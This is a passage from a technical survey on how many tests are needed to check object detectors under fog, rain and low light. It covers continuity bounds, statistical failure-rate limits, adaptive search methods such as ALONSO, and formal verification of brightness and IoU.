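| 0.20 | 4 | 0.05 | 10 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.06 | 4 | 0.015 | 34 | 39,304 | 45 million |
| 0.20 | 40 | 0.005 | 100 | 1 million | 10 billion |

All these counts are for a single scene, and the calculation gives no information about other streets. The count in the top row could still be practical for a whole dataset. A thousand tests on each of the 7,481 KITTI images would take about 7.5 million runs per detector, fewer than the 31 million Li and colleagues carried out. Testing five effects would take about 750 million runs.

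The margin is a bigger problem than the table suggests. It shrinks as the fog thickens, so the detection of faint pedestrians, which most needs checking, also takes the most tests. The margin reaches zero at the fog intensity where the detector stops detecting a pedestrian, so no finite number of tests can show that it detects the pedestrian at every intensity up to that point.

The main obstacle, though, is that testers rarely know L. A calculated limit can be far too high. If it were too high by a factor of 10⁴⁰, the gap between Khromov and Singh's two bounds for ResNet50, the safe radius in our example would shrink from 0.05 to 5 × 10⁻⁴². An estimate from tests can be too low, because tests can prove that a proposed L is too small but never that it is large enough. If the score falls from 0.70 to 0.20 between fog intensities of 0.5 and 0.625, L must be at least 4, but if the whole drop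 happened within a hundredth of that step, L would have to be at least 400.

The limit must also hold for the whole chain from weather setting to final box. If the rendering software changes the picture abruptly at the first trace of snow, no finite L can bound the jump. Non-maximum suppression can also delete a box whose own score hasn't changed, so a limit on the score doesn't guarantee that the detector keeps the box. Proofs over whole ranges of conditions can sometimes supply a usable limit. Gaussian-process estimates replace the strict limit with an assumption about typical smoothness.

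Far fewer tests would be needed if the detector were monotonic, meaning that more fog, rain or darkness never helped it. A single pass with all three at 0.6 would then cover every milder combination, without needing a value for L. Bishop, Bloomfield and Cyra (2013) apply a version of this idea to ordinary software, combining program analysis to check that a function is monotonic with a defined set of tests to verify the function. For detectors, Pettersen and Zhu left open whether failures are monotonic in weather, so relying on monotonicity would be a guess.

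### Gaps in a grid

Without a value for L, testers usually pick a step size. Neurohr and colleagues point out that a very fine grid produces many redundant tests, while any grid leaves gaps where safety violations can go undiscovered. Li and colleagues' nine levels are 0.125 apart. If a detector failed in a band of fog intensities 0.05 wide, and the band could lie anywhere, a grid with that spacing would have a 40 per cent chance of hitting it.

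Adding rain and low light raises the number of settings to 729 but does not change those odds, because the grid still contains only nine fog levels. If testers instead drew 729 settings at random, they would try 729 different fog levels and almost certainly hit the band. This matters when a failure depends on only one effect, as some of Bishop's defects did. One of them caused failures on only 1 in 10,000 random inputs, yet those failures spanned a large part of the range of some variables, because only one or two variables triggered the defect.

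Random choice loses most of this advantage when a failure occurs only within a narrow range of all three effects at once. For example, a cube of failing conditions with sides of 0.05 fills 1/8,000 of the space. The grid would hit it about 6 per cent of the time, and the random settings about 9 per cent.

Combinatorial coverage instead tests only part of the grid. In its simplest form, it requires every pair of levels from any two effects to appear together in at least one test. Nine fog levels and nine low-light levels make 81 pairs, so testers need at least 81 tests, and 81 are enough to add rain as a third effect with nine levels. Testers can construct these tests by numbering each effect's levels from 0 to 8, running every pair of fog and low-light levels once, and setting the rain level to their sum, minus 9 if the sum exceeds 8. With a suitable design, 81 tests are also enough for five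 effects, while the full grid would take 9⁵ = 59,049.

Such a suite will catch any failure that occurs whenever two particular tested levels are combined. It can miss a failure that requires three effects together, and, like the full grid, it does not test fog at 0.55.

Testers also leave some gaps on purpose. Li and colleagues never combined rain with snowfall, so their grid contains no sleet. Neurohr and colleagues warn that ruling out parameter combinations in advance can remove rare but critical scenarios. They also worry about placing test points according to how often conditions occur on real roads, which makes the tests more realistic but assumes that common scenarios are the ones that matter for safety.

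### Counting failures instead of covering conditions

There is a way to avoid the question of continuity altogether. Instead of trying to cover condition space, testers draw n cases at random from the operational profile, the probability distribution of situations in actual use, and count the failures. If the detector fails with probability p on each case, and the cases are independent, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that remains plausible at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

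(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n = 2.996/n, or about 3/n.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the 3/n rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, provided n is above 30.

If a detector passes 300 tests without a failure, its failure probability can be bounded at 1 per cent with about 95 per cent confidence, because a detector that failed in 1 per cent of cases would pass 300 in a row only about 5 per cent of the time. Bounding it at one in a million takes 3 million passes. These bounds hold however jagged the response curve is and however many weather effects are included. So 300 tests can support a statement about fog, rain, snow and darkness together, across all scenes, whereas the Lipschitz argument needed 1,000 tests for three effects in one scene.

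Higher confidence requires more tests, and so does any failure during testing. According to Jackson, it takes about 5,000 failure-free tests to show a failure rate of one in a thousand with 99 per cent confidence. If testers have already found ten bugs, it takes closer to 20,000 further tests without a failure.

Testers also have to decide what counts as one case. At 30 frames a second, one failure in a million frames is a failure about every nine hours, but a single missed frame may do no harm. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) sets a target per taxi operation for a system that detects airport signs. The system must confirm the sign in all but fewer than 2 of every 10,000 operations, and the paper derives the detector's allowable miss rate per image from that target. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating the target directly would take 15,000 taxi operations without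 a failure.

### What a clean run leaves open

The 1 per cent limit applies to the whole mix of conditions, not to each one. Suppose dense fog makes up 0.5 per cent of driving, and the detector fails in it every time and never fails elsewhere. Its overall failure rate is 0.5 per cent, which is within the limit, and there is a 22 per cent chance that 300 random cases include no dense fog. The statistical claim would be true but would not help a driver in dense fog. Average guarantees from conformal risk control, a method for tuning a detector's settings, also don't limit the failure rate in each condition.

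The limit also depends on having the right profile. In the following invented example, the same detector goes to two regions.

| Condition | Failure rate | Share of driving, region A | Share of driving, region B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.1% | 90% | 86% |
| Light fog | 2% | 9% | 9% |
| Dense fog | 40% | 1% | 5% |
| **Overall failure rate** | | **0.67%** | **2.3%** |

Moving four percentage points of driving from clear air to dense fog more than triples the failure rate. Bishop explains that programs can be this sensitive when their usual inputs lie close to a region of failures, because a small shift in the profile can then bring much more of that region into use. For automated driving, Neurohr and colleagues say that testers must argue that the places where they collected data represent the operational design domain.

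Video makes it easy to overcount. Ten seconds at 30 frames a second yields 300 frames, but they all show the same street in the same fog. Treating them as 300 independent tests gives a limit of 1 per cent from what is close to one test. A standard correction treats n frames, in clips of k frames each, as equivalent to

n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent tests, where ρ is the correlation between results within a clip. For ten clips of 30 frames and a ρ of 0.9, the 300 frames are worth about 11 tests. The limit on the failure rate rises from 1 per cent to about a quarter.

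Bishop observed that when the inputs to reactor software drifted in small random steps, as sensor readings do, the chance of a failure fell as the time since the last failure grew. A long run of successes was partly a sign that the inputs had moved away from those that cause failures. Faster drift shortened the gaps between failures, although the average failure rate stayed the same. By this reasoning, a car in patchy fog should lose and regain objects more often than a car in slowly changing fog, even if both miss the same share of objects overall.

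Tests passed by one version of a detector do not count as tests of the next version. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, compares how engineers assess several kinds of system, including image classifiers and automated vehicles, and notes that a change in software, hardware or environment can invalidate a reliability claim. Rerunning a stored test suite on a retrained detector is easy. But if the developers used the failures in that suite to guide the retraining, the cases are no longer an independent sample, and a rerun without failures is weaker evidence than the first run.

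Estimating a very low failure rate also requires very accurate labels. Zhao warns that errors in judging what counts as a failure can make an estimate look more precise than it is. In fog, such errors could bias the result in the detector's favour, because the person drawing the boxes may overlook the same faint pedestrian that the detector misses, and the test would then record a pass.

### Joining local tests to the profile

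Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, combine the two approaches for image classifiers. They want to know the probability λ that the classifier mislabels the next random input:

λ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx.

Here I(x) is 1 if the classifier mislabels image x and 0 if it doesn't, and Op(x) is the probability density of x in the operational profile. Because nobody can check I(x) for every possible image, the paper's method estimates how often the classifier errs in small regions around real images, then uses the operational profile to combine these local error rates into an overall rate. The overall rates for regions A and B above came from the same kind of sum, with three very large regions.

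To score an altered image, the tester needs to know its correct label. Dong and colleagues rely on a property called r-separation, which means that images of different classes in real image collections are at least 2r apart. Since r is normally three to seven times the radius that robustness studies use, an image altered within that smaller radius should keep the original image's label. Dong and colleagues also insist on comparing the classifier's answer with the correct label and not just with its own previous answer because, as they point out, a classifier that answers "dog" to every picture would otherwise count as perfectly robust.

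These regions cover some weather changes but not others, because Dong and colleagues measure distance by the largest change in any pixel value. A light mist that changes every pixel by a level or two stays inside a typical region, but dense fog can change the pixels of a dark coat by a hundred levels, which is far outside it. For detectors, it would make more sense to define the regions by ranges of conditions, such as fog between 0.50 and 0.55 in a given type of scene. A detector version would also need a definition of failure that covers missed, misplaced and false boxes.

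Testers can examine dense fog closely and still estimate the overall failure rate. Zhao describes importance sampling, in which testers run failure-prone cases more often than they occur in use and then correct for the difference. Say dense fog makes up 1 per cent of driving but half of a suite of 1,000 tests, and the detector fails 50 of the 500 dense-fog tests and 5 of the others. The raw failure rate is 5.5 per cent. Weighted by the profile, it is 0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 1%, or about 1.1 per cent, and the testers also have a direct estimate of 10 per cent for dense fog. The weights come from the profile, so an error in the profile affects this estimate as much as any other.

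Testers risk double counting when they add local results to such a sample. If the random cases already include realistic small variations in fog, Zhao advises against counting that variation again as a separate source of failures. According to *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025), how to estimate a whole system's reliability from local estimates and their uncertainties is an open question.

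### When a gap between tests matters

Suppose a manufacturer claims that its detector will find a given pedestrian at every fog intensity up to 0.6, and the detector has passed tests at 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Those four passes can fairly be said to give "little assurance", because a single miss at any intensity in between would refute the claim, and the manufacturer has neither a usable L nor evidence of monotonicity to rule one out. Jackson's "nothing" is still too strong, since failures in ordinary programs tend to fill regions rather than isolated points. But nobody has measured how wide such regions are for detectors in fog, so we can't say how much assurance the four passes give.

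Sampled tests support claims about average performance better. Suppose a detector finds 800 of 1,000 pedestrians at fog 0.5 and 800 at fog 0.6. For it to find only 600 at 0.55, at least 200 pedestrians would have to vanish in the first half of the step and at least 200 reappear in the second. The pedestrians stand at different distances, in different clothes, against different backgrounds, so this would be odd unless something affected all the pictures together, as the rendering software can. But if the pixels change evenly from one setting to the next, a few well-spaced tests are decent evidence about the average in between, and calling them "little assurance" overstates the problem.

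Some gaps also matter much more than others. Zhao recounts a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults were of a kind that each user would meet only once in roughly 5,000 years. A narrow band of failures in fog may be similarly harmless to a moving car. The amount of light that gets through fog depends on density multiplied by distance, so a band 0.01 wide at fog 0.5 is equivalent to a 2 per cent change in distance. For a pedestrian 50 metres away that is 1 metre, which a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers in about two video frames. But a fixed camera watching a motionless person in steady fog could stay inside the same band for hours.

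## Can tests be aimed at the conditions where behaviour changes?

If a detector finds a pedestrian at a fog level of 0.4 and misses the same pedestrian at 0.6, a tester will learn more from a test at 0.5 than from another at 0.1. Adaptive testing uses earlier results to choose each new test. It can often locate the change with far fewer runs than a fixed grid, provided the detector behaves between tests roughly as the method assumes.

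### Halving the interval

Binary search is the simplest adaptive method. The tester starts with a fog intensity at which the detector finds the pedestrian and a higher one at which it doesn't, tests the midpoint, and repeats this on the half where the detector finds the pedestrian at one end and misses it at the other. Seven tests narrow an interval of width 1 to less than 0.01.

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian at intensities between 0.35 and 0.45, finds the pedestrian again up to 0.7, and misses at every intensity above that. A binary search tests 0.5 (found), 0.75 (missed), 0.625 (found), 0.6875 (found) and 0.71875 (missed), and closes in on 0.7 without testing anything below 0.5. The flip at 0.7 is real, but the lowest flip is at 0.35, so a tester who reports that the detector works up to 0.7 has overlooked the misses between 0.35 and 0.45. Binary search reliably finds the lowest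 flip only if the detector is monotonic, and whether detectors are monotonic under changes in weather remains an open question.

### Searching for failures

Some testers want examples of failure rather than a limit. *Systematic Testing of Convolutional Neural Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2017) describes software that places a car on a road background. In the main example, three numbers between 0 and 1 set the car's sideways position, its distance and the picture's contrast, so the search covers only combinations of these three numbers instead of all possible images.

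They chose points in this box in two ways. One was a Halton sequence, which fills the box evenly without forming a grid. The values along one axis are 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8 and so on, and the other axes are divided into thirds and fifths instead of halves. A suite of 729 such tests would include 729 different fog levels. Randomly chosen tests would too, but they would leave more clumps and gaps in the box.

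The adaptive alternative fits a statistical model to the scores so far. For each untested point, the model predicts a score μ with a standard deviation σ. The search next tests the point with the lowest μ − kσ, where k sets how much weight uncertainty gets. If k is 2, a point with a μ of 0.5 and a σ of 0.05 has a value of 0.4, while a point with a μ of 0.6 and a σ of 0.2 has a value of 0.2. The search tests the second point because its score, though predicted to be higher, could turn out much lower.

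Dreossi and colleagues tested two detectors on 1,000 pictures of a Honda Civic on a country road. They found that SqueezeDet had a blind spot for cars at a middle distance on the right, and YOLO had one on the far left. They chose the pictures with the Halton sequence rather than the adaptive search, so the result doesn't show how much that search would have saved.

Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2023), in *Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline*, searched for such errors by brute force. Their software cuts a car out of a photograph, recolours it, turns it, resizes it and paints a background from a text description. Each picture takes about 50 seconds to make. In one foggy street, the detector FCOS labelled a purple coupé as a suitcase against all 16 backgrounds. When the researchers turned the car by 10 degrees, FCOS labelled it correctly against all 16.

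Such a narrow error is also a problem for adaptive testing, because a smooth model fitted to tests 20 degrees apart could miss it. However, the software generates each rotated view afresh, so more than the angle may have changed. Boreiko and colleagues also picked out extreme cases, which can't be used to estimate how common such errors are. They did find errors specific to one detector. In one group of pictures, RetinaNet labelled a yellow sports car a motorcycle every time, while Faster R-CNN made no mistakes, so the car was evidently recognisable.

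### Testing without new labels

Metamorphic testing doesn't need hand-drawn boxes because it compares the detector's outputs before and after a change that shouldn't matter. *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (2019) applied the idea by inserting extra objects into photographs.

Wang, Ishimoto and colleagues developed this further in *Uncertainty-aware Metamorphic Testing for Robust Object Detection Models*. They pasted an object, such as a mobile phone, near a man the detector had already found, first at full distance, then at a half, a quarter and an eighth of that distance, and finally at zero. The detector still had to find the man, give him the same label, and draw a box of roughly the same shape in roughly the same place. With 100 pictures at each of the five distances, 20 violations in total would give a failure rate of 20/500, or 4 per cent.

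*TigAug* (2025) tests traffic-light detectors by adding rendered weather to photographs and treating it as a harmless change. The detector's output should stay consistent with its output on the original photograph, and consistency is judged by mAP so that a slight shift in a bounding box doesn't count as an error. This is reasonable for drizzle, but in fog that lets through less than 1 per cent of the light, the traffic light may no longer be visible. Testers therefore still have to decide how intense the weather can be before it stops being harmless.

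A weaker rule would avoid this problem by requiring only that an object detected at fog 0.6 also be detected at 0.4. Testers could check this on any unlabelled dashcam footage. They would need to look at each violation, because the box at 0.6 might be a false positive, but every genuine violation would show the non-monotonic response that makes binary search fail.

### Predicting settings that nobody has tested

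Li and colleagues built their grid of 4,201 weather settings to evaluate how well ALONSO, an adaptive method, finds the performance boundary at a pooled F1 of 0.65. Because they had measured the whole grid, they could hide the results, let ALONSO uncover them one at a time, and count its mistakes.

The five effects form 21 groups: five single effects, nine pairs and seven triples. With three detectors, this gives 63 grids, of which 43 contain a boundary and 20 meet the requirement throughout. Li and colleagues kept the existing drops or flakes in each picture fixed and only added more as the intensity rose, which removes one of the false causes of flips in rendered weather.

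ALONSO predicts untested settings with a Gaussian process, the same kind of model that Dreossi and colleagues used. The model treats the F1 scores at all settings as random quantities with a joint normal distribution, in which nearby settings have similar scores. A formula called the kernel says how similar. In ALONSO, two settings at distance r have a correlation of

exp(−r² / (2 × 0.24²)).

Suppose the average F1 is 0.70 and a single test gives 0.60. Ignoring measurement noise, the model then predicts the following.

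| Distance from the test | Correlation | Predicted F1 | Share of original standard deviation left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 (one grid step) | 0.87 | 0.61 | 49% |
| 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 81% |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 99% |

With several tests, the predicted difference from the average at an untested setting is kᵀ(K + ε²I)⁻¹y, where y lists how far each measured score lies from the average, k holds the covariances between the untested setting and each test, K holds the covariances among the tests, ε is the noise and I is the identity matrix. The inverse keeps two neighbouring tests from counting as two independent pieces of evidence.

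A predicted score μ and standard deviation s give the probability that a setting meets the requirement:

p = Φ((μ − 0.65)/s),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

### Choosing the eighth test

Li and colleagues work through one run in detail, for YOLO11s on the 81 combinations of fog and low light. The run began with seven tests, at the four corners, the centre and two random settings. ALONSO then chose the eighth test as follows.

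1. For each of the 74 untested settings, it calculated p. At fog 0.5 and low light 0.875, the predicted F1 was 0.658 with a standard deviation of 0.078, so p was 0.543, close to a coin toss.
2. It measured the doubt about each setting as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a coin toss and zero for a certainty. The sum over all untested settings is the total doubt.
3. It drew up a shortlist of the eight settings nearest the requirement, measured in standard deviations, and the eight with the largest standard deviations. Two appeared on both lists, leaving 14.
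4. For each of the 14, it calculated how much a test there would reduce the total doubt, averaged over the results the test might give.

A test at fog 0.5 and low light 0.875 would reduce uncertainty about that setting by 0.248 and about the other settings by an expected 1.278, for a total of 1.526. Most of the benefit would therefore come from learning about neighbouring settings. The total for the next-best test was 1.499. The detector failed the chosen test, with an F1 of 0.643.

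Seven tests later, the model's predictions were much less uncertain. At fog 0.375 and the same low light, it predicted a score of 0.673 with a standard deviation of 0.025, and the fifteenth test gave 0.668. The outcome at another candidate setting was more uncertain (0.190 against 0.146), but testing there would have revealed less about other settings. A straight line between the two measured scores puts the boundary at fog 0.465.

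After each test, ALONSO counts the untested settings still in doubt, meaning those whose 90 per cent range includes 0.65. It stops when three counts in a row are each at most a tenth of the grid. A tester can apply this rule without knowing the hidden results.

### How well the aiming works

Li and colleagues ran ALONSO from ten starting points on each of the 19 three-effect grids that contained a boundary. It stopped after testing 69 of the 729 settings on average. Each test runs the detector on 7,481 images, so stopping there cuts the number of image evaluations per grid from about 5.5 million to about 520,000. When they stopped, 188 of the 190 runs had wrongly passed at most 5 per cent of the failing settings and wrongly failed at most 5 per cent of the passing ones.

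They compared ALONSO with other ways of choosing tests, using the same Gaussian process each time to predict the results between tests. One came from *HiddenGems* (Petrov, Fang and colleagues, 2022), which mapped where a simulated automated vehicle copes with a jaywalker, using a sixth of the simulations a full sweep would need. This method alternates between testing near the predicted boundary and testing far from earlier tests. Another, the "straddle" rule, favours settings where the prediction is both uncertain and close to the requirement. A third, contour tracing, finds one point on the boundary and then follows the boundary from cell to cell.

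| How the next test is chosen | Average tests per run (limit 128) | Runs that stopped within both error targets, out of 190 |
|---|---|---|
| ALONSO | 69 | 188 |
| HiddenGems, as its text describes it | 78 | 181 |
| Straddle | 82 | 154 |
| Largest uncertainty anywhere | 104 | 115 |
| Grid that becomes finer | 106 | 160 |
| Random | 112 | 44 |
| Contour tracing | 122 | 4 |

Contour tracing did badly because a boundary among three effects is a surface, and it used 87 per cent of its adaptive tests up to the 64th on the remaining corners of cells it had already reached. ALONSO's lead over HiddenGems is small. They disagreed on 11 of 9,120 predictions for settings between the grid points, and ALONSO was right on seven of those. Aiming tests at the requirement evidently matters more than the exact rule for choosing them.

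Li and colleagues describe a related method from 2025, in which Pengcheng Wang, Huanyu Liu and Junbao Li used a Gaussian process with several kernels to reconstruct a detector's whole performance surface under changes in brightness and contrast. The whole surface stays useful if engineers later raise the requirement from 0.65 to 0.70. But a tester with one fixed requirement saves effort by concentrating on the boundary, where small errors can change the verdict. Predicting 0.66 when the true score is 0.64 reverses the verdict at 0.65, while predicting 0.75 when the true score is 0.80 changes nothing at either requirement.

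The Gaussian process also accounts for much of the accuracy. Without one, a tester might give each untested setting the verdict of its nearest tested neighbour. With tests on the progressively finer grid, this method gave the wrong verdict for 15.1 per cent of untested settings, compared with 2.4 per cent when a Gaussian process used the same tests. With random tests, the figures were 8.8 and 3.3 per cent. Verdicts alone omit useful information, because scores of 0.66 and 0.80 both count as passes, although only the first suggests that a failure is near. When ALONSO chose the tests for the Gaussian process, the error fell to 0.17 per cent.

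The surface has to be fitted to measurements from the detector being tested, so a manufacturer that replaces its detector needs new measurements. Li and colleagues fixed the tests in advance and swapped the fitted surfaces between detectors. Verdicts were wrong in 34.5 per cent of cases with another detector's surface, against 0.95 per cent with the detector's own. Shifting a shared surface up or down to suit each detector still left 12.3 per cent wrong with the same amount of testing, so the detectors differ in the shape of their response as well as its level.

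### Is this an answer to the pessimists?

ALONSO's results are the strongest evidence that a finite test suite can support conclusions about untested weather. The most relevant results come from 304 settings between the grid points, which Li and colleagues rendered and measured. ALONSO gave 23 wrong verdicts in 9,120 predictions for these settings. If unexpected dips in pooled F1 filled 1 per cent of the condition space, about three of 304 randomly chosen settings would fall in a dip. The 9,120 predictions contain only 912 distinct answers, repeated over ten starting points, and the researchers had already examined these settings during development, so the error rate on new settings could be somewhat higher. Even so, pooled F1 in this rendered weather seems smooth enough to predict.

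That smoothness is also an assumption of the method. The kernel's length of 0.24 is almost two grid steps, so if a band of failures 0.05 wide lay between two comfortable passes, the model would predict passes there with high confidence until a test happened to land in the band.

*The sample complexity of level set approximation*, a theoretical paper from 2020, shows that the number of tests needed to find a boundary depends heavily on how smooth the function is. In the worst case, finding the boundary to within an error ε takes a number of tests proportional to 1/ε^(d/β), where d is the number of effects and β, between 0 and 2, describes the smoothness. With three effects, halving the error takes 8 times as many tests if β is 1 (which corresponds to a Lipschitz bound) and 2.8 times as many if β is 2. With five effects, the factors are 32 and 5.7. Choosing tests adaptively doesn't remove this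 growth in the worst case.

*Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* varies five parameters to test a motion planner, the software that chooses a vehicle's path, in ten simulated scenarios such as another car cutting in. Its method, GUARD, uses the straddle rule and learns from the results how quickly the outcome varies with each parameter. It then marks each setting as a pass, a fail or unknown. After 1,000 tests, at a confidence level of 70 per cent, GUARD classified 94 per cent of the parameter space as a pass or a fail, but it identified only 59 per cent of the region where the planner failed, and 5.9 per cent of its predicted passes were wrong.

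HiddenGems did much worse in the same comparison, identifying 15 per cent of the failing region. It performed well with one or two parameters, and had used 33 levels for each when there were two. Five parameters with 33 levels each make 39 million combinations, so Tu and colleagues cut the number of levels to six.

*Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (2020) treats uncertainty more carefully. Its method splits the space into pieces and uses a fitted model's errors to mark each piece safe, unsafe or unknown at a stated confidence. In Tu and colleagues' comparison, the method identified 17 per cent of the failing region, and 24 per cent of its predicted passes were wrong.

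GUARD's results look much weaker than ALONSO's, but its task was harder. It had two more parameters, and its outcome was the smallest distance to another vehicle in one simulated run. That distance can change suddenly if a vehicle pulls out a moment later, whereas ALONSO's outcome was an average over thousands of pictures. Tu and colleagues also list smoothness as a limitation of their method.

ALONSO can miss rare failures even when the score is smooth. In its two failed runs, both with Faster R-CNN, it wrongly passed one of six failing settings and one of thirteen. With fewer than 20 failing settings, a single wrong pass exceeds the 5 per cent target. The stopping rule allows up to 72 of the grid's 729 settings to remain in doubt, so a failing region of six could be left entirely unresolved. A better detector is likely to have a smaller failing region, so a stopping rule based on the whole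 grid suits it less well. A stricter rule might require that no setting near a known or suspected failure remain in doubt when testing ends.

All these tests also used rendered weather. ALONSO can locate the boundary precisely in simulation and still be wrong about a real road, for example if the renderer exaggerates darkness as the simulated Eindhoven junction did.

### From thousands of pictures to one street

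F1 pooled over 7,481 pictures changes little when the detector misses one more car, but F1 for a single picture can change a lot, because the picture may contain only four cars. Li and colleagues show three consecutive frames from one KITTI drive with fog and low light both at 0.25. YOLO11s found two of the four vehicles in the first frame, one in the second and two in the third, so F1 fell from 0.67 to 0.40 and then returned to 0.67. It stopped detecting the nearest parked car after the first frame and detected a more distant one in the third. Across many pairs of consecutive frames, the verdict changed in 11 per cent of pairs in clear air and 17 per cent at fog 0.5.

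They then tried to predict the boundary for a single frame. The pretrained network DINOv2 turned the clear picture into a list of numbers. A small network used these to predict F1 at all 729 combinations of fog, low light and rain, and ALONSO combined that prediction with results from similar-looking frames on the same drive. For frames it had not seen, 77.8 per cent of the verdicts were right, compared with 66.0 per cent when every frame received its drive's average response. Four tests on the frame itself raised accuracy to 82.0 per cent, but the method still passed 16 per cent of the settings at which the detector failed.

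Even these figures depend on having tested frames from almost the same spot. When Li and colleagues held out frames at random, copying the response of the most similar-looking frame gave the wrong verdict for 24 per cent of settings. When they held out a continuous stretch of road instead, the error rate rose to 39 per cent, slightly higher than the 38 per cent from using the drive's average.

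## Can mathematical proof cover a whole range of conditions?

Formal verification calculates limits on what a network can output for every input in a set, such as one photograph at every brightness within a stated range. If the lower limit on the score for a pedestrian is above the score threshold, the score can't fall below the threshold anywhere in that range, including at levels nobody tested. The calculation uses the network's own weights, so it doesn't rely on a guess about how steeply the score changes with brightness.

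### Bounding a score

Suppose a pedestrian's score depends on a change in brightness, b, as follows:

s = ReLU(1 + 2b) + ReLU(1 − 2b) − 1.5, with b between −0.25 and 0.25.

Both units stay switched on over this range, so the two terms in b cancel and the true score is always 0.5. Interval arithmetic, the simplest way to calculate bounds, keeps only the lowest and highest values at each step. Each unit can output anything from 0.5 to 1.5, so their sum lies between 1 and 3, and the score between −0.5 and 1.5. These bounds are correct, but they can't show that the score stays above a threshold of 0.25. The lower bound comes from adding the first unit's minimum, at b = −0.25, to the second unit's minimum, at b = 0.25, and no single picture has both values of b.

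Splitting the range reduces this error. For b between −0.25 and −0.125, the first unit outputs at least 0.5 and the second at least 1.25, so the score is at least 0.25. The other three quarters give the same bound, so four short calculations prove that the score never drops below 0.25. Splitting the range into halves would prove only that it never drops below 0. As with grids of tests, the number of calculations grows quickly as inputs are added.

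A better method keeps b in the formulas instead of replacing each unit's output with a pair of numbers. A ReLU's output is never less than its input, so the score is at least (1 + 2b) + (1 − 2b) − 1.5 = 0.5. This bound requires no splitting. CROWN, a widely used method of this kind, carries such straight-line bounds through a network layer by layer. The best verifiers combine these bounds with splitting. They either find a proof, find a counterexample that anyone can check by running the network on it, or run out of time.

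### Writing light and weather as inputs

A verifier needs the change in the picture to be written as mathematics. Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, did this for a prototype Airbus network that labels a 32 by 32 greyscale picture as an aircraft, a vehicle, a person or none of these. For brightness, they put an extra layer in front of the network. This layer takes one new input, b, and adds it to every pixel. The verifier keeps the picture fixed and lets b take any value between two limits.

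For contrast, the extra layer calculates each pixel as

x = μ + c(x′ − μ),

where x′ is the original value, μ is a fixed grey level and c is the unknown. The formula multiplies c by the picture, and verifiers typically support only linear operations, so Elboher and colleagues had to fix the picture and build a separate network for each one.

They tried to prove that the label stays correct for each of the 1,145 test pictures the network had labelled correctly. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and "noise" means that each pixel can change independently by up to the stated amount.

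| Change allowed | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, up to 0.1 either way | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| Brightness, up to 0.5 either way | 87% | 13% | 0% |
| Contrast multiplied by 0.5 to 1.5 | 73% | 27% | 0% |
| Contrast multiplied by 0.1 to 1.9 | 21% | 79% | under 1% |
| Noise, up to 0.05 per pixel | 21% | 30% | 49% |

The brightness and noise figures leave out 48 pictures for which the analysis didn't finish within the 80-hour limit per picture. Noise was the hardest case because it gives the verifier 1,024 unknowns instead of one and includes every pattern an attacker might choose. The results for brightness are encouraging, since 0.5 is half the distance from black to white. But the formula for brightness doesn't cap values at white, so the proofs don't cover glare strong enough to erase an outline.

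A proof for every brightness change up to 0.4 includes every change up to 0.2, so Elboher and colleagues could also use binary search safely, which a tester of single conditions can't. They settled about 60 per cent of their queries by such deductions, without running the verifier.

The standard fog formula, I = R × t + L × (1 − t), can be rewritten as I = L + t(R − L), which is the contrast formula with the fog's brightness L in place of μ and the transmitted share of light t in place of c. The same encoding would therefore work for fog if everything in the picture were equally far away, but in a real street distances differ. If a share t of the light arrives from a car 20 metres away, only t⁴ arrives from a pedestrian at 80 metres, and a fourth power isn't linear. A verifier could split the full range of t into many short ones and enclose the curve between two straight lines on each. This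 looks feasible for a picture with known distances, because the fog still adds only one unknown.

Rain and snow are harder to cover with a proof. If every streak stays in place, a renderer can vary the streaks' opacity with a linear formula, but the proof then covers only that one pattern. If the streaks can move, pixels switch between covered and uncovered, and 400 streaks with two coordinates each add 800 unknowns. Wet roads and settled snow would also need a model of how surfaces reflect light.

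### Boxes, overlap and duplicates

A classifier only has to give the correct class the highest score, but a detector must also put a box in the right place. Cohen and colleagues, at Airbus and the French research centre ONERA, developed a way to bound IoU, which measures how closely the predicted box matches the true one. An existing verifier first calculates the lowest and highest possible values of the box's four coordinates. Their method then finds the lowest IoU that any box within those limits could have.

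Suppose the true box is a square running from 0 to 10 in both directions, and the verifier proves that each edge of the predicted box is within 1 of its true position. Ordinary interval arithmetic gives an overlap between 64 and 100 and a predicted box area between 64 and 144. The combined area could be as large as 100 + 144 − 64 = 180, so the lower bound on IoU is 64/180, or about 0.36, which fails a pass mark of 0.5. This repeats the mistake in the toy score by combining an overlap of 64, which requires the smallest predicted box, with an area of 144, which requires the largest.

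Cohen and colleagues avoid the problem by using the fact that moving one edge of a box closer to its true position, while the others stay put, never lowers the IoU. The worst box must therefore have every edge at one end of its range, which leaves only 16 boxes to check. In the example, the smallest box is the worst, with an IoU of 0.64, so the detector passes.

They tested the method on two small networks, one that locates a handwritten digit on a black background and one that locates a runway. Each experiment used 40 pictures. The runway pictures were synthetic views of Reykjavík's domestic airport in clear weather, reduced to 256 by 256 pixels. The table shows how often CROWN's coordinate limits led to a proof that the runway box would keep an IoU of at least 0.5.

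| Change allowed | Proved with interval arithmetic | Proved with the exact IoU bound |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, 0.0004 | 25% | 97% |
| Noise, 0.0008 | 0% | 28% |
| Brightness, 0.004 | 78% | 94% |
| Brightness, 0.008 | 11% | 67% |

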